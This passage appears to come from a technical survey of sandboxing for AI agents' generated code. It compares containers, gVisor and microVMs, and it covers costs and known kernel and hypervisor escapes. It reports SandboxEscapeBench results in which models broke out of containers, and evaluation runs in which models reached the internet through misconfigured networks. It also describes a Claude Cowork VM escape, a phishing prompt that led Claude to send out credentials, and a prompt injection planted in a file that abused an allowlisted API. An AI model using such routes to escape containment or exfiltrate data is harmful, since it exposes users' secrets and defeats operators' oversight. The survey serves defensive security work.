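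The trusted computing base for protecting the host's files therefore no longer includes the guest kernel. It still includes the processor's support for virtualisation, the hypervisor and the host's kernel. The host's kernel is no smaller than before, but code in the guest can't call it directly and can trigger only the parts that serve the virtual machine. D'Aprano's point about Python's text type applies here too.

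Virtual devices account for much of what a guest can reach. Firecracker, which Amazon wrote for its cloud services, creates microVMs with little more than a disk, a network card, a serial port and a vsock. The vsock is a direct channel between guest and host that needs no network. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives each agent's job its own Firecracker microVM, partly because vsock lets the host expose only selected channels to the guest.

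A full virtual machine treats the credentials file in the same way, but it usually emulates many more devices, such as a graphics card, a sound card and USB ports, and each adds code that a guest can attack. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that an ordinary virtual machine of this kind failed to contain an agent, and Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) repeats its warning that even a display adds something an attacker can exploit. Anthropic cautions that a virtual machine isn't automatically more secure than gVisor, because much depends on the hypervisor and its device code.

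| Arrangement | Answer to the request | Must work correctly | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock or Seatbelt | Host kernel refuses | Host kernel and the rules | Permitted files; most of the host kernel's system calls |
| Container | Host kernel finds no file | Host kernel and container software | Mounted folders; most of the host kernel's system calls |
| gVisor | Sentry finds no file | Sentry and host kernel | Mounted folders; the Sentry |
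| MicroVM | Guest kernel finds no file | Processor, hypervisor, host kernel | Shared folders and channels; a few virtual devices |
| Full virtual machine | Guest kernel finds no file | The same, with more device code | Shared folders and channels; many virtual devices |

All five also leave open whatever network access the harness permits, and the processor's own leaks, such as Spectre.

### SideKernel

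The virtual machine protects the credentials only if nobody shares them with it, but an agent working on a user's project needs some of the user's files. SideKernel, the microVM sandbox for Macs that Prasakis built after his survey, shows the resulting compromises.

Typing SideKernel's command in a folder starts a new microVM through Apple's Virtualization framework. The microVM runs a small Linux kernel and a copy of Ubuntu Linux, and SideKernel checks both against known fingerprints. SideKernel automatically shares the current folder with the guest. A program inside the guest handles the shared folder and communicates with the host over vsock. The agent can request other files while it runs, but the user has to approve each request in a window on the Mac.

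The agent needs a key to use its language model, and SideKernel normally keeps that key out of the guest. A proxy on the host intercepts the agent's requests and adds the key before forwarding them. The exception is a first login from inside the sandbox, after which SideKernel moves the key to the Mac's password store and deletes the guest's copy.

The credential-stealing version finds no `~/.aws/credentials` when a user starts SideKernel in a project folder, but starting it in the home folder presumably shares the credentials automatically. Prasakis accepts that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in the shared folder. He chose to share it because agents on the host already work that way and the people in his survey had complained that sharing files with a sandbox was difficult.

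Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar tools using 23 convenience tests he wrote himself, such as whether pasting an image works and whether installed packages remain after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. The tests provide little evidence about security, and SideKernel has had no formal security review. SideKernel did worst on networking, passing three of five tests, because a user can switch off outside traffic but can't permit a chosen list of sites. Prasakis doesn't report start-up time or runtime overhead.

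He argues that it is secure because the agent can't reach the host's kernel. He considers containers weaker than microVMs but declines to rank Seatbelt against containers, because he thinks the answer depends on the threat model. Seatbelt shares the host's kernel, as a container does, but also enforces a detailed policy there.

### Limits on time, memory and processes

The rules about files don't stop the looping version. Most harnesses use a timeout for that, but a timeout alone can leave a second process running. If the function starts another process and then loops, the harness kills only the process it launched when time runs out. The kernel gives the second process a new parent, and it keeps running. The background process in UT Austin's slides, which outlives the grading, is an example of the same problem.

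A harness can send the kill signal to a whole group of related processes. This stops careless code, but hostile code can leave the group by starting a new session. The kernel offers two better methods. If the job has its own process namespace, the kernel kills everything in the namespace as soon as its first process ends. If the job has its own control group, the kernel puts every new process in that group, and the harness can kill them all at once. The code can't leave the control group unless the harness has given it permission to change groups. Stopping a virtual machine ends every process inside it.

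A timeout also doesn't limit what code does before it expires. *Running Untrusted Python Code* points out that code can fill the memory or produce gigabytes of output within a two-second limit. The service it describes uses `setrlimit`, a system call that caps a process's processor time, its memory and the size of any file it writes. The timeout is still necessary because a program that sleeps uses no processor time and would never reach the processor-time cap.

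These limits mostly apply to each process separately, so ten processes capped at 1 GiB each can use 10 GiB in total. A control group counts the whole job together, so it can enforce two of the limits in UT Austin's grading rule, 1 GiB of memory and 128 processes. If the job tries to start another process, the kernel returns an error, and if it runs out of memory, the kernel kills a process in the group. The ten-minute limit still needs a timer, because control groups restrict a job's share of the processor, not its total running time. For the 2 GiB of scratch space, the harness can mount a temporary filesystem of that size. Capping the size of each file wouldn't be enough, since the code could write thousands of small ones.

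Limits on processor share are only approximate. In *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, Khan (2026) limited containers to 50% of a processor and measured average use of 61% on one cloud machine and 72% on a Mac.

Sandlock avoids control groups so that it can run without special setup. Instead, its supervisor counts new processes and adds up the memory programs request. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for buggy code that takes too much by accident, but they say control groups are stronger against code that deliberately seeks ways to use memory without requesting it in the usual way. A virtual machine gets a fixed amount of memory when it starts, so runaway processes inside it mainly exhaust the guest's resources. The hypervisor process should still run in a control group on the host.

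### What each arrangement costs

*Nanvix* (2026) gives the most useful comparison of start-up times because it covers several setups on one server. The times run from when a client sent a small web request to when it received the reply, with nothing running beforehand, so they include creating the sandbox, connecting it to the network and starting the program. *Nanvix* presents a competing system of the same name, but the figures for the established tools don't depend on how well that system works.

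| Arrangement | Start-up time | Cost while running |
|---|---|---|
| Plain process | 3.3 ms (*Nanvix*) | Web request takes 0.12 ms (*Nanvix*) |
| Sandlock | About 6 ms, including 5 ms added (Wang and Zheng) | None measurable for Redis (Wang and Zheng) |
| Docker container | 554–568 ms on a cloud server with fast storage; 1.5–1.9 s on a Mac (Khan) | Redis at about 76% of normal speed (Wang and Zheng) |
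| gVisor | 161 ms (*Nanvix*) | Web request takes 0.39 ms (*Nanvix*) |
| Firecracker microVM | 1,055 ms from a full boot; 69 ms from a snapshot (*Nanvix*) | Web request takes 0.24 ms (*Nanvix*) |
| Cloud Hypervisor virtual machine | 1,048 ms from a full boot; 41 ms from a snapshot (*Nanvix*) | Web request takes 0.20 ms (*Nanvix*) |

The sources used different machines, so the table doesn't show that gVisor starts faster than Docker. For example, Pydantic measured 195 milliseconds for a local Docker container, about a third of Khan's figure. Typical times can also leave out the slowest starts. In the *Nanvix* test, the slowest 1% of gVisor starts took at least 1.19 seconds.

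A snapshot is a saved copy of a running machine's memory, which lets a new machine skip the boot. Snapshots matter more for microVMs than for ordinary processes, which Linux can copy very quickly. According to *Aquifer*, a microVM can't start as a quick copy because the host has to create a new virtual processor, network card and disk for each one.

Firecracker's best-known figures are much lower, at about 125 milliseconds to boot and 3 MB of memory overhead per machine. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) repeats these figures, which come from the 2020 paper on Firecracker. The older boot time covers only booting a minimal machine, whereas the newer figure of 1,055 milliseconds also includes the network and the first reply, so the difference doesn't mean that Firecracker has become slower.

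Isolation itself often accounts for only a small part of a container's start-up time. Khan found that creating namespaces took about 8 milliseconds, less than 1.5% of the total. Docker spent nearly all the rest on other preparation. With fast storage, the size of the container's image (the package of files it starts from) made almost no difference as long as the image was already on the machine. Start-up times varied more between images on a slower disk (15%) and on a Mac (22%).

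When the container image isn't already on the machine, the delay can be much longer than any in the table. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container that needed `pandas` and two other large libraries on a machine with no copy of the image. It took 17.4 seconds, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer with the libraries. Preparing the right image in advance is hard with agents, because they choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. In 31% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent imported new packages after its first turn.

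The Readie system keeps a small collection of snapshots with common libraries already loaded. It picks the best match for each script, clones a container from it, runs the script and destroys the container. In tests, restoring a snapshot took 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte of memory, so a 32 MB snapshot with `pandas` and three related libraries should be ready in about 0.42 seconds.

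Whether startup time matters depends on how often the harness starts a new sandbox. An agent that runs forty commands, each in a new Firecracker machine, would spend about 42 seconds booting them, according to the *Nanvix* figures, or 2.8 seconds with snapshots. Sandlock would add about 0.2 seconds for the same forty commands.

### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a different arrangement for each of three products. The chat service, claude.ai, runs generated code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and its files last for one session. The user's credentials file is on a different computer. Anthropic mainly has to protect its own servers, and its customers from each other.

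Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works on the developer's own machine. At first it asked permission before it changed files, ran commands or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic then added an OS sandbox, which uses Seatbelt on macOS and the namespace tool bubblewrap on Linux, and permission requests fell by 84%.

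This sandbox allows reading, restricts writing to the project folder, and blocks the network by default. The stealing version can open the credentials file unless someone has blocked access to that folder, and it fails only when it tries to send the contents. A process outside the sandbox also decides whether each command runs inside it, so a prompt injection or a careless click can let a command run outside it.

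Claude Cowork does general office work, and Anthropic didn't expect its users to judge whether a shell command was safe, so it gave Cowork a full virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. The virtual machine has access to the folder the user selected and a folder of Claude's settings, while the user's credentials stay in the host's password store. The user can share a folder read-only, or with permission to write but not to delete. The second mode would stop a program from deleting files, but presumably not from overwriting them with nothing.

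The virtual machine has six main isolation controls. Anthropic says two of them would still work if an attacker gained full control of the guest, because they are enforced outside the guest kernel. These two are probably the hypervisor's boundary and the vsock channel, which Anthropic names as the protection around the shared folder. The other four depend on the guest kernel, so an attacker who controls it can switch them off.

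The same reasoning applies to any virtual machine. An attacker who controls the guest's kernel can bypass the user accounts, seccomp filters and firewalls inside the guest, but is still limited by which folders the host shares and which channels it opens. Such an attacker could presumably also tamper with Cowork's network proxy, which runs inside the guest and checks traffic to Anthropic.

The virtual machine caused two problems. Anthropic first ran the whole agent inside it, so Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The agent now runs on the host, and only the code it generates runs in the virtual machine. Companies also complained that their security software, which checks employees' computers for suspicious behaviour, couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the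 same as live monitoring.

Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors have been dependable in its products, and that a component it wrote itself caused the most serious failure. This is the company's own account, but it fits the idea that widely used boundaries have been tested more than the code around them.

### Destroying the machine

Access rules restrict what a job can do while it runs. Destroying the sandbox afterwards also guarantees that nothing the job changed inside it remains for the next job. This removes any damaged guest system files, background processes, altered libraries or compromised guest kernel.

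*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) recommends a new sandbox for every session, because a sandbox that persists across users can carry contamination from one user to the next. Monty's reused worker processes have the same weakness.

The guarantee's trusted computing base includes the harness, which has to destroy each sandbox reliably, start the next one from a clean image, and keep jobs from sharing writable storage. A shared package cache, for example, would let one job leave an altered package for another. The sandbox boundary also has to hold for the whole job, because destroying the sandbox doesn't remove anything that has already escaped to the host.

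Saving a sandbox's state can let hostile changes outlast the session. SideKernel creates a new machine for every session, but its `save` command stores installed packages and changed settings in an image that later sessions use. If hostile code has altered a program before the user saves, those later sessions will include the altered program. Rolling a sandbox back to an earlier snapshot removes contamination only if the snapshot is older than the contamination. Saving and restoring snapshots also takes time. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that E2B, a sandbox service for agents based on Firecracker, took 1,072 milliseconds to save a machine's state and 425 to restore it on the researchers' own hardware.

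Even a clean snapshot can create security risks. Every machine cloned from it begins with the same memory, including any password stored there. The clones also start with the same random-number generator state, so they could generate identical secret keys unless something refreshes that state.

A harness can hide most of the start-up delay by keeping a pool of unused machines ready. *The Computer System Trail* calculates the pool size as the number of new machines needed per second times the seconds each takes to start. For 100 machines a second at 0.125 seconds each, the harness needs 13. At 1.055 seconds, the full boot time reported in *Nanvix*, it would need 106. The pool doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as the harness destroys each machine after one job.

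Destroying a virtual machine can't undo anything that happened outside it. Files deleted from a shared folder are lost unless the user has a backup, and an agent that keeps notes between sessions may have stored a hidden instruction in them. Most importantly, data that the code has already sent can't be recalled. If that data might include a key, someone has to cancel the key, because a stolen copy still works after the machine is destroyed. Anthropic gives each Cowork machine a limited token for one session, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's own credentials.

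## How does code break out of a sandbox or virtual machine?

Code usually breaks out of a sandbox or virtual machine through an unsafe configuration, a flaw in the kernel that the sandbox shares with the host, or a flaw in the software that creates the boundary. That software includes hypervisors, virtual devices and container runtimes (the programs that set up and start containers).

### Unsafe configuration

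Sometimes code can break out because the operator's settings give it more access than intended, even though the kernel and hypervisor work as designed. An operator might start a container with the host administrator's powers, or let it write to the folder that holds the host's system settings. Giving a container control of Docker is just as dangerous, because Docker can do almost anything on the host.

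Even people who study escapes make configuration mistakes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The benchmark puts a model in a container inside a virtual machine, and the model has to read a file outside the container. During development, the researchers built the virtual machine from a standard image whose default password and login key were public. The container could reach the virtual machine over the network, so some models logged in without breaking the container's isolation. The mistake exposed the virtual machine's files, but not the computer running the tests. The researchers fixed it by turning off password logins and giving each virtual machine its own key.

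Configuration errors can give sandboxed code access to a network as well as a disk. According to InfoQ (2026), misconfigured networks gave Claude models internet access in six evaluation runs, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

### A flaw in the shared kernel

Linux keeps copies of recently used files in an area of memory called the page cache, so programs can read them without waiting for the disk. A container shares this cache with its host.

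A Linux flaw called Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) let an ordinary user change four bytes in the cached copy of any file they could read. University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) dates the flaw to a version from 2017. An attacker could alter a trusted program in the cache to become root, the administrator account with full control of the machine. Security staff at UCLA (2026) warned that code in a container could use the flaw to reach the host, and that inspecting the disk might find nothing because only the copy in memory changes.

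The flaw became public on 29 April 2026, and UCLA's notice mentioned reports of real attacks the next day. The fix was a corrected kernel, which Ubuntu released the same week, according to Private DevOps' *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*. Operators generally had to restart their machines for it to take effect.

The mistake was in a module that lets programs use the kernel's encryption functions. A function that summarises a CSV file doesn't need that module, so a seccomp filter strict enough to block access to it should have prevented this attack even before the patch. In a virtual machine, the same flaw would have given the code control of the guest kernel but not, by itself, of the host.

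### Flaws in the software that creates the boundary

Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) was a flaw in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. It let code in a guest run commands on the host, on both Intel and AMD processors. On a cloud server, that could expose all the other customers' virtual machines. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*, the flaw had been in Linux for 16 years.

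Underhill (2026), in *Januscape Linux VM Escape Flaw Affects Intel and AMD Systems*, reports that a patch for the flaw arrived in June 2026, before the public advisory of 7 July. The university knew of no attacks at that point, but a demonstration was already public. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* says this demonstration crashes the host's kernel. A crash is less serious than an attacker taking control of the kernel, but it would still stop every virtual machine on the server.

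Flaws in virtual devices can also expose the host. *CVE-2026-27211* (2026) describes one in Cloud Hypervisor versions 34.0 to 50.0, which determined a virtual disk's format from data that the guest could change. A hostile guest could exploit this to read any host file that the hypervisor's own process could read. Confining that process with an OS sandbox would therefore have greatly reduced the exposure.

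Attackers can also exploit flaws in the software that manages virtual machines. NVD's *CVE-2026-7374* describes a flaw in KubeVirt, which runs virtual machines on clusters of servers. A user with permission to edit one part of a cluster could take over a server and possibly the entire cluster. Because the attack required an account with that permission, code confined in a virtual machine couldn't have used the flaw on its own.

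### SandboxEscapeBench

SandboxEscapeBench measures how well models can exploit publicly known weaknesses. Each of its 18 scenarios contains at least one such weakness, added on purpose. Four scenarios involve orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. Eight involve the container runtime and its settings, and six involve the kernel.

An expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 according to how long a security professional would need. Level 1 means less than ten minutes, and level 5 means one to two hours. Two other experts rated the scenarios independently and mostly agreed to within one level.

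The prompt instructs the model to escape its container but does not identify the weakness. The model can run commands, usually as root within the container, and succeeds only if it submits the text of the hidden file. Each model gets five attempts at each scenario, or 90 in all.

The outer virtual machine makes the test safe to run, because a model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues excluded attacks on the hypervisor from the benchmark, so the results don't show how well the virtual machine would resist a model trying to break out.

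The first results appeared in March 2026. Marchand and colleagues soon added newer models because one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, had solved nearly all of the benchmark's tasks. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded for ten of the 13 models.

| Model | Token limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 47 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
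| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 67 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 87 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 14 | 52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100 | 87 | 66 | 0 | 47 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 69 | 0 | 33 | 66 |
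| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 71 | 0 | 47 | 68 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 86 | 30 | 87 | 84 |

Most of the larger models escaped every time at levels 1 and 2, where the scenarios mainly involve configuration mistakes. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the first round, notes that these mistakes are easy to make in developers' tools and hastily built harnesses. The summary also says that no model solved the hardest scenarios, but the full results show a few successes by Opus 4.5 at level 5.

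Mythos Preview succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic announced it less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5, which suggests rapid progress, but some of the improvement probably comes from the newer models having 40 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). In the first round, success rose steadily with the number of tokens. An attacker can also pay for more tokens, and many of the first-round attempts cost only about a dollar.

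In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, apparently because the model's own attack had crashed it. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would end the attack and alert the operator. The model's score might otherwise have been higher. GPT-5.2 scored low at least partly because it stopped before using its full budget in 92% of its failed attempts.

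Level 4 has only two scenarios, so it may not be harder than level 5, even though the results make it look that way. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at level 4 (30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 60%).

Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it. The success rates alone don't justify this advice, because correct settings and up-to-date software would remove the weaknesses the researchers added. But good maintenance can't always prevent such weaknesses. After Copy Fail became public, even a carefully configured container host could have a known hole in its kernel until the operator installed a fix.

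### Claude Cowork

In July 2026, the security company Accomplish AI reported that an agent in Claude Cowork's local virtual machine could read and write files all over the user's Mac. Its researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message, and the agent escaped the virtual machine. The company estimated that about 500,000 local Cowork users were affected (The Hacker News, *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM*, 2026).

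Cowork had shared the Mac's entire disk with the virtual machine, with permission to read and write, but only the guest's root account could see it. Each session ran under an ordinary account, which had access to the folders the user had connected. Accomplish's researchers used a known flaw in the guest's Linux kernel to give the agent root access, which let it open any file available to the person logged in to the Mac, including cloud credentials. The hypervisor didn't fail, and The CyberSec Guru's *Claude Cowork Sandbox Escape Lets AI Agent Break Out of Linux VM* likewise reports that the attack didn't target Apple's virtualization software or macOS.

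Anthropic's description of Cowork, which mentions access to the selected folder and a folder of settings, was therefore true of the session's account but not of the whole guest. Only the guest's kernel kept the version of the CSV function that steals data from reading `~/.aws/credentials`. Although Cowork ran a full virtual machine, it in effect relied on a Linux kernel to protect the user's files, as a container does.

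Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and didn't issue a direct fix. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026, in Japanese) says this was because the attack depends on a Linux flaw, which Cowork could remove by adopting the Linux patch. Newer versions of Cowork run in the cloud by default, where the user's disk isn't attached. But people who run it locally remain exposed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*.

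SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reports that Linux's developers had fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June. A guest with the corrected kernel would resist this attack, but Oren Yomtov, the Accomplish researcher who led the disclosure, objects that Linux regularly has such flaws, so a patch protects users only until the next one. His argument is the stronger one. If Cowork shared only the connected folders, an attacker who gained root in the guest could open nothing else on the host, whichever kernel flaw they had used. Accomplish recommends that change, or at least sharing the disk read-only, though read-only access would still expose the credentials.

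On Windows, the security company Armadin showed that an attacker who can already run programs on the user's computer could run commands as root in Claude Cowork's virtual machine and remove its network restrictions. Anthropic doesn't consider this a security issue because the attacker has to be on the host already, according to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026).

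NVD's *CVE-2026-7574* describes a separate flaw in the Mac version. Before starting the virtual machine, Cowork checked that the image file existed and had the right version marker, but it didn't check the contents. Another program on the Mac could alter the image, and every later session would start from the altered copy. Rapid7 (2026) lists the fix as upgrading Claude Desktop beyond version 1.2278.0. SideKernel's fingerprint check should catch this kind of change.

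### Compared with language-level rules

The same questions apply to language-level restrictions: how much code has to be correct, how hard it is to find an exploitable flaw, and who fixes it.

| Boundary | What must be correct | What it took to break | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted CPython | Interpreter, permitted libraries and the list of forbidden routes | Two holes in pysandbox in less than a day | The sandbox's author; CPython's maintainers for memory errors |
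| Monty | Its interpreter and the harness's functions | One complete break within 48 hours, then none in the second round | Pydantic, and the harness's author |
| Container | Host kernel, runtime and settings | Copy Fail, public nearly nine years after it entered Linux | Kernel and runtime developers, Linux distributors and the operator |
| Virtual machine | Processor, hypervisor, host kernel and settings | Januscape, public after 16 years | The same groups, plus whoever supplies the guest image |

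Language-level rules depend on a list of forbidden routes, which Stinner could never complete. A virtual machine doesn't depend on anything like that list, though it does depend on the host's kernel, where the Januscape flaw was. Linux is many times larger than CPython, so language-level rules would do better if only size mattered.

Copy Fail and Januscape may have lasted so long because they were hard to find, or because too few people were looking in the right place. A late disclosure also doesn't rule out that someone found and used a flaw earlier without reporting it.

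Google paid $250,000 for Januscape, a working escape from a virtual machine, through a program that invites researchers to attack KVM in a laboratory (Ars Technica, *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*, 2026). That is one company's price, and the flaw may have cost far more or less to find. There is no comparable price for getting past a language-level rule, though the quick defeat of pysandbox suggests that it costs much less.

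Escapes from virtual machines are more common than that price might suggest. Januscape was its discoverer's third Linux kernel exploit in about two months, according to The Hacker News (2026). One of the others, ITScape, was the first publicly demonstrated escape from KVM on ARM processors. In March, an advisory from Openwall (2026) described another KVM flaw, which let a guest crash the host or corrupt its kernel's memory. GajShield, a security vendor, describes another escape, Zapscape, which works only if the operator lets untrusted guests run their own virtual machines. A harness for short generated scripts rarely needs that feature, so the operator can usually leave it off.

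Finding such flaws may also be getting easier. The researcher who discovered Copy Fail used AI-assisted analysis, according to the University of Toronto. SandboxEscapeBench measures the ability to exploit published flaws rather than find new ones, which matters whenever operators are slow to install patches.

This evidence isn't enough to calculate how often each kind of boundary fails, which would require knowing how many hostile programs ran behind each one and how many escaped. Vulnerability records don't contain those numbers, and UCLA's notice doesn't count the attacks that used Copy Fail. SandboxEscapeBench has a known number of attempts, but its researchers added the weaknesses themselves. The case for ranking a virtual machine above a restricted Python therefore rests on how the two work and on a small number of well-documented failures.

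Linux's developers can at least fix a kernel flaw once for everyone, which isn't possible with Python's reflection. The KVM flaw in Openwall's advisory was reported privately on 4 March and published on 30 March, with instructions for applying the patch to older kernels.

A patch still has to reach the machine that runs the code. The University of Wisconsin–Madison advised administrators to check with their Linux supplier for the Januscape patch, because a fix in the main version of Linux may not have reached the version they use. A harness that runs virtual machines has to update at least two kernels, the host's and the guest's. If it starts guests from snapshots, it also has to make new snapshots after each update, because an old snapshot restores the unpatched kernel.

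## What harm can code do without breaking out?

Even a microVM with no flaws won't stop code from misusing access it has been given, including access granted carelessly. For example, a harness might copy in a CSV file of customers' names and addresses, and leave the network open so that the summary function can install `pandas`. A hostile function can then read the file and send it to another machine.

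Tuttle (2026) writes in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that isolation without control over outgoing traffic "contains the process, not its consequences". Tuttle works for Vercel, which sells sandboxes with such controls, but the point holds for any product.

UT Austin's slides compare two ways of starting the same Docker container. One gives the container the host's whole disk and control of Docker. The other gives it a read-only copy of the submission, an empty scratch folder and no network. Both use the same kernel mechanisms, so we can't tell from the word "container" which access a program has. According to the slides, the security property is the "delegation list", meaning everything the job may name, mount, connect to and consume. To judge an intact sandbox, we have to go through that list and ask what a hostile program could do with each entry.

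### Secrets and files inside the sandbox

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's staff with a phishing email that looked like a routine request from a colleague. It asked the recipient to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps along with instructions to read `~/.aws/credentials`, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. An employee ran it. Anthropic reported that Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions of the prompt.

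This attack needed no clever code or text hidden in a file. Anthropic's defences inside the model are designed to detect actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had typed the instruction. Attackers succeed against Claude Opus 4.7 in only about 0.1% of single attempts on a benchmark of prompt injections, but the model's ability to spot a stranger's instructions doesn't help when they arrive as the user's own. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

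Anthropic concludes that only the environment can reliably defend against this kind of attack. Limits on outgoing traffic would block the sending, whatever anyone intended, and limits on file access would keep `~/.aws` out of reach. The exercise used a single prompt, so its success rate of 24 out of 25 isn't an estimate of how often such attacks work in general. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that rate, because either limit, correctly set, would have stopped all 24.

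The simplest way to protect credentials is to keep them out of the sandbox and have a proxy outside add them to the job's requests, as SideKernel's proxy does. The proxy must decrypt an encrypted request before it can add anything. The system in Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) therefore creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox, so that software inside accepts the proxy as if it were the real destination, such as GitHub. The authority's private key stays outside the sandbox.

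Hostile code can't copy a credential it never sees, but it can still use the credential for as long as the job runs. If the proxy adds a token that can delete repositories, the code can delete them, so the credential should permit only what the job needs. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* describes a further limit, in which the proxy adds a key only to requests with a particular path and method. Other requests still go to the service without the key unless the operator adds a final rule that rejects them.

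The proxy also becomes part of the trusted computing base, so a flaw in how it handles keys can expose them, as happened in Docker Sandboxes. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs and keeps their API keys, the secret strings that identify a customer to a service, on the host. Users can install third-party kits, packages of settings and tools for an agent, and approve which services each kit may use a key for. According to Docker's description in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), versions from 0.43.0 onwards recorded the approved destinations but didn't enforce them for these kits. If a kit's author changed the destination in an update and the user launched the updated kit, the proxy would send the user's real key to the new address.

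The microVM worked throughout, and the API key never entered it. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the flaw affected keys for 13 services, and that the logs didn't record that the proxy had added a key to the request. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. The security company that found it demonstrated the theft with a test key, and the findings don't confirm widespread exploitation, according to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*.

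Cancelling a stolen key may come too late. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University, who published 300 container images with decoy keys inside. In the first round of 100 images, bots typically tried the Amazon keys within 51 seconds of publication, and they had tried all of them within 15 minutes. In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions. Bots emptied the accounts behind unrestricted keys but never used a restricted one to run a model. People constantly search public images for keys, so a key stolen from a sandbox may take longer to be misused. Still, restricting a key's permissions limits the damage even before somebody notices the theft and cancels the key.

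A proxy can't do the same for data, because the summary function has to read the customers' addresses, or at least the columns it summarises. The harness can leave out every other file and any columns the job doesn't need. Hostile code can still read whatever remains, so the only way to protect that data is to control what leaves the sandbox.

### Approved network destinations

Most sandboxes control egress, the network traffic that leaves the confined environment, with an allowlist of destinations. Claude Cowork's list had to include `api.anthropic.com` because the product can't work without Anthropic's model. An outside report showed Anthropic that this entry also let an attacker steal files. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files in the folder to the attacker's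 account on Anthropic's file-storage service. The proxy that checked outgoing traffic allowed the upload because its destination was on the list.

Anthropic now prefers to think of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" rather than a place Claude may contact, because approving an address approves every function reachable through it. Cowork needed `api.anthropic.com` to get the model's answers, but allowing that address also allowed file uploads to any account.

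To fix this, Anthropic put a second check inside the virtual machine, a proxy that intercepts traffic to Anthropic. It passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic couldn't make this check on its own servers because requests from Cowork look the same there as requests from any other customer.

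An approved server can also pass data on to somewhere that isn't approved. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July 2026 through a service that their sandbox's rules let them contact. GitLab concludes that if a program can take over an allowed destination, it can reach whatever that destination can reach. People who write allowlists usually consider what data could leave through each entry, but they also need to consider what the destination can contact and how likely its software is to have a flaw.

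Vercel Sandbox has the same weakness. Its firewall runs on the host, outside the microVM, so the confined code can't switch it off. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it first gives the destination's hostname in an unencrypted field. The firewall checks this name against the allowlist and, for an ordinary approved domain, lets the connection through without decrypting it. Vercel acknowledges in its documentation that this controls only which hostname a connection requests. Several applications can share the infrastructure behind that hostname, and the encrypted request may be meant for a different application from the one the allowlist was meant to permit.

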